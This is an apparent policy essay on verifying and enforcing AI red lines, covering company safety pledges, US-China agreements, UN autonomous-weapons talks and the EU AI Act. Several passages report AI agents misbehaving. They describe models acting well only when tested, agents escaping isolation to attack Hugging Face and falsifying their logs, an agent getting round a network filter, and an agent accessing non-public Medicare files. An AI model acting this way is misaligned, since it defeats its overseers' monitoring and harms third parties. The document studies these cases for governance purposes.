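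Inspectors can easily notice a model deployed at scale, but checking it is harder. A service with millions of users can't be secret, and an inspector can open an account. But the operator may recognise the inspector and provide a safer model than other customers get. A full check would have to cover every running copy. Scher and Thiergart think the best hope is to confine the weights to a few closely watched data centres, which requires security that could take many years to build. Once the weights of a small model are published, people can run it on a laptop, and inspectors have no realistic way to monitor them.

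A company or agency might secretly use a forbidden model for its own research or for cyberattacks, with no customers who could expose it. If this use needs thousands of chips, compute accounting may reveal it. If it needs only 100 of a site's 10,000 chips, that 1 per cent falls within the sensors' margin of error. Baker and colleagues think that chip features and network taps might detect such small uses, but neither is ready. Whistleblowers are also less help here, because very few people need to know about the use.

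Models may also hide some behaviours in tests, so an honest developer could still be wrong about whether its model complies. Inspectors could confirm that a certain test ran on a certain model and that nobody altered the result, but not that the test measured the right thing. If a model recognises the test and behaves well only while it lasts, the conclusion will be false even though every record is genuine. The Beijing scientists' red line against systems that mislead their regulators was an attempt to deal with this, but checking that line runs into the same problem. Inspectors could learn more by watching the model in everyday use or studying its training, but developers would have to reveal considerably more confidential information.

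Military and police uses combine most of these difficulties, and the government under suspicion is also the one that would have to admit the inspectors. Small models are often enough for a narrow task, the sites are secret, and staff who talk may go to prison. Police use is somewhat easier to detect because it affects the public. People who lose services under a social scoring scheme may work out why, and journalists or courts can take up the matter without an inspection. But a weapon can look the same from outside whether a person or a program selects the target, and the evidence is in software and logs that the armed forces control.

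Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, because this would make verification much harder. But armed forces that want their own AI systems have strong reasons to put data centres there.

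## Company pledges made to governments: the Seoul commitments

No international inspectorate for AI exists, and governments have so far relied mostly on promises from companies. The most important are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul organised by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later.

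### What the companies and the governments promised

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. The strongest pledge is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep the risk below its thresholds (AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

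This is close to a development red line, except that each company sets its own line. The text also gives the companies a good deal of discretion. They assess for themselves whether the remaining risk is below the threshold. They may keep sensitive commercial information from the public, though they should share more with their home governments. Their approaches "may evolve", provided that they publish the changes and the reasons for them.

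The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) that they planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds of severe risk, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Their two examples of severe risk were models that could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

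The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement. Zhipu therefore promised more than its own government did. The Paris summit ended without shared thresholds, and no minister in Seoul had promised to act against a company that broke its pledge.

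### What a broken pledge costs a company

The commitments are voluntary and include no penalties, so enforcement depends largely on publicity. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that shows which signatories have published a framework and which have not. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks' contents. They cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their dealings with regulators.

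Customers can apply more pressure by writing safety terms into their contracts, and governments are large customers. Investors may worry about lawsuits, but they also profit when their company launches first, so they could press for either caution or speed.

Governments can also threaten to legislate if companies fall short, although the threat only works if companies believe it. Existing law helps a little too. In the United States, a company that publishes a safety promise and secretly breaks it may be illegally deceiving its customers or shareholders, but a company that openly withdraws the promise is not.

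### Who published a framework, and what is in it

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published the framework they promised by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. METR lists six companies with no published framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

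This pledge was very easy to check, but a company caught without a framework had still saved itself the work of writing one. The pledge could therefore only work if companies wanted to avoid bad publicity more than they wanted to avoid that work, and eight companies evidently did not.

The other 12 published frameworks, and more than half of the frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted came out in 2025, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. Stelling and her colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the 12 against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so at least some of the shortfall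 is probably by choice.

| Part of the framework | Best score | Results for the 12 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model | 75% | Ten scored 50% or more |
| Promise to stop if safeguards fall short | 50% | Eight scored 25% or less |
| Executive in charge of risk | 75% | Eight scored 0% |
| Internal audit | 50% | Seven scored 0% |
| Search for previously unknown risks | 10% | Nine scored 0% |
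| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | All scored 0% |

These grades assess documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. Measuring a young industry against nuclear power is also a little harsh. I would therefore put less weight on the totals than on the gaps, especially those that affect the central Seoul pledge.

Four companies earned half marks for their promise to stop. OpenAI would "halt further development" at its highest risk level, but its framework does not cover withdrawing models already in use. Meta would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so it could continue if a rival already sold something equally dangerous. xAI says it "may temporarily" shut a system down. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without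 measurable conditions, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken its promise.

Some frameworks also became weaker. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind changed one threshold from roughly doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research to "substantially accelerating" it. The company also allowed itself to weigh its risks against those its competitors were already creating. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, although the Seoul text requires companies to publish their reasons.

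### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic did publish its reasons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, was an early template for the other frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the original version, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

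Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now commits to following the industry-wide recommendations only when it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same. It also promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that are "not hard commitments".

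The main argument is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic (2026) also explained that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. This reason is more troubling for red lines in general. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such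 trials finish.

Anthropic can argue that it kept its Seoul pledge, because a clause lets approaches evolve and the company explained itself at length. But the pledge restrains a company very little if the company can drop its promise not to build a dangerous model simply by explaining why. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such pledges worthless.

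That goes too far, because Anthropic kept the safeguards it had built under the old policy. But the promise failed as a red line before anyone had tested it. Anthropic acknowledges that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful rivals went ahead. The company issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a fourth.

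### OpenAI stops work after its agents attack Hugging Face

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are better evidence for voluntary restraint. Between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

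OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September, it announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, at which its framework calls for a halt until suitable safeguards are in place. Two days later it began releasing the model, but reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

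Another pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its top models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that got round a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

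Despite fierce competition, OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch without a regulator ordering it to. But the company itself decided what to stop, for how long, and when its safeguards were good enough. Its framework gives its leadership the final say, including the power to accept any remaining risk. The victim of the July attack noticed it and went public, but if a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's own network, outsiders may never hear of it.

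### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also called for companies to coordinate the pace of development and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match that commitment.

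Embedded evaluators could fill the largest gap in the frameworks, since none of the 12 companies had promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings. The American nuclear regulator sets a good precedent by stationing resident inspectors at every operating power plant. Those inspectors, however, work for the government and have legal backing. If evaluators are in an AI company only by invitation, the company must not be able to edit their reports, hide its most worrying models or end the arrangement after a bad finding.

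On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

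The accord's contents would still be an improvement. When Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks, OpenAI was the only one of the six signatories to score above 25 per cent for oversight by a board risk committee, and OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero for internal audit. The difficulty is again how to deal with companies that don't comply. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", but he can do little more than object without a statute to apply.

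November's Paris Call has no sanctions either, and one of its signatories, Mistral, had missed the Seoul deadline.

### What voluntary pledges are good for

Governments have sensible reasons for starting with pledges. Sixteen companies signed on the first day of the Seoul summit, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force more than four years after it was signed. The pledges did not need parliamentary ratification, and companies could join even if their governments stayed out.

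Companies can also include details that legislators would struggle to write and keep up to date. Amazon's framework spends nearly three pages on security and names specific encryption standards. Naver, a South Korean company, plans to re-evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold.

Pledges can also prepare the way for law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all draw on company frameworks. Anthropic says its own policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous chemical and biological requests. The company is not a neutral judge of the policy, but the claim is plausible because staff can insist on a safeguard more easily when a launch depends on it. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

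The case against pledges is that companies are least likely to keep them when they matter most. A company can easily promise to stop while its models are far below the threshold, but stopping becomes much harder once it has a valuable model ready and a competitor close behind. Under several frameworks, companies also measure risk against what competitors do, so when one lowers its standards, the others may lower theirs without breaking their pledges. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, fairly responds that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their rivals ignore them.

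Many companies might accept a limit if they knew that their rivals were observing it too, but they cannot inspect one another's laboratories. Anthropic's new conditional commitments depend on knowing whether rivals comply. Governments are better placed to find this out, and to deal with a company that refuses to join. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, welcomed the Seoul pledges but said that regulation would have to accompany them, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

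### Making companies keep their own rules

The smallest legal step would be to require companies to follow the frameworks they have already written. The Future Society reports that participants in the Athens Roundtable suggested regulators should measure how well companies do this. Regulators could start quickly, and companies would find it hard to argue that their own rules were unworkable.

California has gone some way towards this. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The fine is also small. By the basic penalty formula, even if the state caught 95 per cent of violations, a $1 million fine would deter only those worth less than $19 million to the company, and releasing a leading model a few months early could be worth far more.

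A larger fine would encourage vagueness, because a company that is fined for breaking a firm promise but not for making a vague one would have its lawyers change "will" to "may". The law therefore has to specify what a framework must contain, as the EU's code of practice does with the backing of fines under the AI Act. It could also require companies to notify regulators before weakening a threshold, so that they could not rewrite their rules just before breaking them.

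Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious scheme in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one. In a strict version, a developer that could not get a certificate from its private regulator would lose its licence to operate, which is a much heavier sanction than bad publicity. The scheme would also let governments use specialists they could not afford to employ.

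The weak point is that the developer pays the certifier. Suppose a certifier earns $5 million a year from a client and would lose a licence worth $50 million if the government caught it approving an unsafe model. If the chance of being caught is one in 20, the expected loss is only $2.5 million, so approving the model is more profitable. Refusing becomes the better choice only if the chance is above one in ten. The government therefore still needs its own inspectors, though fewer of them.

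A European medical device case shows how certification can fail. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The certifier announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010.

Certifiers of frontier AI would be under particular pressure to keep their clients happy, because they would have so few. A certifier with six clients would lose a sixth of its income, on average, if one left. Governments could reduce this pressure by assigning certifiers to developers at random and paying them from a common levy. If several countries also agreed to license the same certifiers and honour one another's refusals, a developer that failed in one country could not get certified in another.

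## Promises between rival governments: US-China talks and autonomous weapons

Countries need a lot of trust to honour one another's certificates, and the United States and China, which lead the field in AI, trust each other very little. So far their leaders have made each other a few political promises. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

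The promise covers only that decision, so a government can keep it and still let AI interpret radar warnings, rank targets and draft the options a president has a few minutes to choose from. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the promise an important point of agreement, even as both countries showed signs of building AI more deeply into their nuclear systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

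Nobody can check whether either government is keeping the promise. Each stated it in its own account of the meeting, and neither account provided for inspections or defined "control". The evidence would be in command software that neither country would show a rival.

The promise may hold anyway, because few leaders want to hand such a decision to a machine. The United States had already adopted a similar rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. For a government with that reluctance, the gain from a breach (G in the penalty formula) is zero or less, so it complies even if nobody is watching. The exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack and wants a system that could retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built one, called Perimeter, though by most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker.

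### Two versions of the September 2026 agreement

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, focused on creating a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with an agreement on that channel and a regular dialogue.

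The governments published separate texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In both, they agree to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote "in November 2026". The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text keeps "AI".

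The difference in names would matter if an official later argued that an ordinary model was not "super" enough to count. It matters more that neither passage defines an incident, names an office that will answer, or sets a deadline for replying. Neither passage forbids anything, so the agreement contains no red line.

### What came of the November round

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the coming talks in Shenzhen to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Frudd,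 *Bessent*, 2026).

The November exchange did take place, at least between the leaders. Public accounts do not show that officials held a separate session, shared any testing methods or opened the incident channel. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included the military promise. Xinhua carried only a more general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

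This promise is broader than the one from Lima but much vaguer. It would cover every drone strike if it applies to "any military decisions", but would exclude most of them if it applies only to "major military actions". An officer who approves forty machine-chosen targets in an hour is also "involved" in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could start relying on the machine's recommendations. Seven weeks before the summit, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and nothing in Bessent's account would obviously restrict that command.

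### What an incident channel needs

The channel is more practical because neither government has to give up a weapon. It is meant to stop either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network by mistake, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American addresses and have to guess who had ordered it.

American officials can explain the intrusion only if they know about it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but to the state rather than to the officials who would staff the channel.

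Governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Triolo considers unauthorised access by an autonomous agent a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's threshold, officials might have to send so many notices that the urgent ones got lost, but under Chan's they would miss early warnings. The two countries could use both thresholds, calling immediately about serious harm and sending a monthly list of other incidents.

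Triolo also thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff. They would have to find out which company's system was responsible, get it stopped and judge whether its records were reliable, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify their logs. They would also need permission to speak. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take calls on the military hotline. According to The Straits Times, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days.

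In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with part of this problem by agreeing to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Staff there work around the clock and exchange notices in fixed formats, so a duty officer can send a routine message without asking a minister what to say.

A useful notice may also reveal what an unreleased model can do, and the victim's reply may reveal how its defenders spotted the intrusion. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well both sides protect such information. A short notice could omit most of it by giving only the time, the network addresses, whether anyone ordered the operation and whether it has stopped.

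Chinese officials may not believe even a prompt notice. Suppose they initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that the intrusion was deliberate. An innocent government would always call it an accident, but a guilty one might do so 80 per cent of the time, so the American denial lowers their estimate only to 44 per cent. If the intrusion then stops within an hour, as 90 per cent of accidents but only 20 per cent of attacks would, their estimate falls to about 15 per cent. The channel would therefore reassure people mainly when the sender can take an action that an attacker would prefer to avoid.

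### Testing the channel on the Medicare incident

ChinaTechNews reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September.

OpenAI reported the access 10 to 15 weeks after it happened, and for most of that time the company didn't know about it. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. But suppose the files had belonged to China's health ministry, the channel had already existed, and Chinese officials had noticed the intrusion in June and called. American officials could truthfully have said only that they knew nothing, which is also what a guilty government would have said.

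A legal duty to report would have shortened only the last part of the delay, the 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out. California's rule might not have applied, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic risk. Opening some files would also be less serious than the harm Chan has in mind, although it fits Triolo's trigger exactly.

The channel would therefore have to carry questions as well as notices. A government that noticed a strange intrusion could send the details, and the other would have to pass them to its AI companies and reply within, say, two days. For that to work, companies would have to log every outside system their agents contact and be able to search the logs quickly. Either country could require this of its own companies without waiting for an agreement.

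### Red lines for nuclear command systems and infrastructure

Shortly before the September summit, two participants in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing proposed prohibitions, according to The Straits Times. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance, healthcare and other critical infrastructure.

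Jiang wants the US and China to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same term to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, because one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake that response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

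These red lines are much more specific than the Shenzhen promise, but a breach would be hard to prove. The victim of a cyberattack may be able to trace it to a country, but cannot easily tell whether a person or a program started it. Sisson's rule also puts an honest government in a difficult position after an accident. If it says its AI acted without orders, it admits to crossing the red line, and if it says a person gave the order, it admits to an attack. Leniency for promptly reported accidents would be especially important here.

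A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command systems, whoever starts them, would be easier to police, because the victim would only have to show that an intrusion happened and where it came from. But each side probably wants to keep the option of attacking those systems in a war, and spying can look very similar to preparing an attack.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China has an obvious office to consider them, the arms control department of its foreign ministry, which handles AI. In Washington, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies divide responsibility for AI, and the Treasury Secretary has been the public face of the talks.

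### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Many countries have been trying to agree at the United Nations about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In an interview on the podcast *Global Dispatches*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traced these discussions to a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator. Since 2014, diplomats have held them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict particularly inhumane weapons such as blinding lasers.

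A group of government experts worked from 2024 to 2026 under a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text without settling whether it would become law.

The group finished in September 2026. Its report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on cuts, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The cuts removed references to design and development, so the report says little about what armies may build. They also removed references to predictability and traceability. Without a requirement to keep records, investigators would find it much harder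 to establish whether a person chose the target.

Most countries want a treaty. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that 163 states voted in October for a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China was one of nine states that abstained.

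However, the Convention works by consensus, so the votes of 163 states cannot overcome one objection. When its review conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers such as the European Union. Russian diplomats had raised a similar objection in 2024 (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

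Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the drafting through the last night and describes it in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By two in the morning, he reports, the text called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still refused, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

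During the two-year extension, the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A binding treaty is still possible, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insists in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), but any party can block it again in 2028.

Opponents of a ban can point out that autonomous weapons defend airspace, keep soldiers out of danger, and keep working when the enemy jams radio links. Even Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion piece that calls for enforceable limits, expects responsible governments to use them. It would forbid their use against civilians, and describes a Russian drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ukrainian investigators concluded from the wreckage that onboard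 AI had chosen the target. The drone had no components for remote piloting. A treaty could use this sort of physical evidence, but it would be available only after people had died.

On 20 November, Bessent was presenting human control of military AI as a major achievement of Trump's trip, while American diplomats at the Geneva conference were resisting binding rules on nearly the same subject. The US government can hold both positions because its promise to China contains no definitions that anyone could use against it.

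### Modest talks or false comfort

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. China is behind in AI but near enough to think it can catch up, so neither side will accept a limit that might decide the race. He still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks, VOA reports. Sisson also expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

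Critics worry that people will rely on promises that no one checks. Legislators may put off domestic rules because they think the presidents have dealt with the matter, and the more scrupulous government may keep its promise while its rival breaks it. The Soviet Union continued its weapons programme under the Biological Weapons Convention, which is a good reason to take this worry seriously.

There is little sign so far that either government has taken false comfort from the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said afterwards that the agreement would not affect the competition. The danger is greater for parliaments and the public, who hear that humans will stay in control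 but may not learn that nobody has written down what this means.

A modest start can lead further, even if McGuire is probably right about the present. Washington and Moscow agreed on their first hotline in June 1963 and less than two months later signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect from abroad. The United States and China may also have to choose a next step that each can check without the other's help.

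### How reciprocity enforces a promise between two rivals

Without a court or inspectorate, each government can still threaten to stop complying if the other stops. Suppose a year in which both comply is worth 3 to each, and a year in which neither does is worth 1. A government that cheats while the other complies gets 5 that year. Let d be the value a government places on next year relative to this one, so d = 0.9 means it values next year 10 per cent less.

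If the other side responds to a breach by abandoning its own restraint for good, a cheat gets 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year. Complying is better when

3 / (1 − d) > 5 + d / (1 − d),

which simplifies to d > 0.5. If a breach stays hidden for k years, the cheat collects 5 in each of them and the condition becomes dᵏ > 0.5. With three years of concealment, d has to exceed 0.79, and with five years 0.87. So reciprocity also depends on detection, though it needs no outside body to impose the penalty.

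Compliance also depends on both sides expecting the relationship to continue. Trump told reporters after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins", Frudd reports. If a government has a d of 0.9 but sees a 40 per cent chance each year that somebody will win outright and make further restraint pointless, its effective d is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. It would comply only if a breach would come to light within a year. This calculation leaves out the prize for winning, which would make restraint harder still.

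A government could also wrongly conclude that the other has cheated. If each government has a 5 per cent chance of making this mistake every year, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If either government responded to apparent cheating by ending cooperation permanently, the agreement would probably collapse within a decade. Suspending cooperation for a limited time is safer, and the incident channel could prevent some false alarms.

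A government must also be willing to carry out the threat. "If you let a machine launch your missiles, we will too" is not very convincing, because a government that did this would mainly endanger itself. Responding to an attack on a hospital by attacking another hospital would hurt innocent patients. Reciprocity suits the exchange of incident notices much better, since a government that stops receiving them can stop sending them with little harm to anyone else.

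### Why reciprocity is harder among many states

In a treaty with 128 parties, a state that stops complying in response to one violator also stops complying towards the other 126. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties reflects this difficulty. A serious breach of a two-party treaty allows the other party to suspend or end it, but in a treaty with many parties, a single state can usually do so only if the breach specially affects it or radically changes every party's position. Article 60 also doesn't allow states to respond to a breach by suspending or ending provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people, so a state probably couldn't lawfully answer unlawful attacks by autonomous weapons with similar attacks of its own.

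Most members cannot make a threat that matters. Russia would hardly change its plans because Panama or New Zealand threatened to build autonomous weapons. States that could put pressure on the violator may each hope that another will take on the burden. Breaches also become more frequent as membership grows. If every state has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the rules in a given year, two states will both comply in 98 years out of 100, but 128 states will all comply in only about 28.

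A powerful country outside the agreement can also undo it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating among themselves, as other governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew from it because they wanted mines for their defence. They could not withdraw only with respect to Russia.

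Under a trade agreement, a country can punish a violator by raising tariffs on it alone. Restraint in AI is harder to withdraw from just one country, because a government that retaliates by training a forbidden model abandons its restraint toward all of them. A large group would therefore do better to withhold something else from the violator, such as access to the group's markets, and to identify violators through a form of peer review designed for states that distrust one another.

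## Binding law in Europe: the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

Members of the European Union (EU) can enforce common rules without threatening one another. When a member country ignores an EU law, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can take the country to the Court of Justice, which can order it to pay a lump sum or a daily penalty. Companies answer to national regulators and courts in all 27 countries, and in some cases to the Commission itself.

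The EU applied this system to AI with the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha contrasts the Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most AI policy elsewhere. The Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

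### Ten prohibited practices

Most of the Act regulates AI that remains legal, but Article 5 contains outright bans. Eight have applied since 2 February 2025 and two since 2 December 2026. They prohibit:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques that are likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that are likely to cause such harm
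- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
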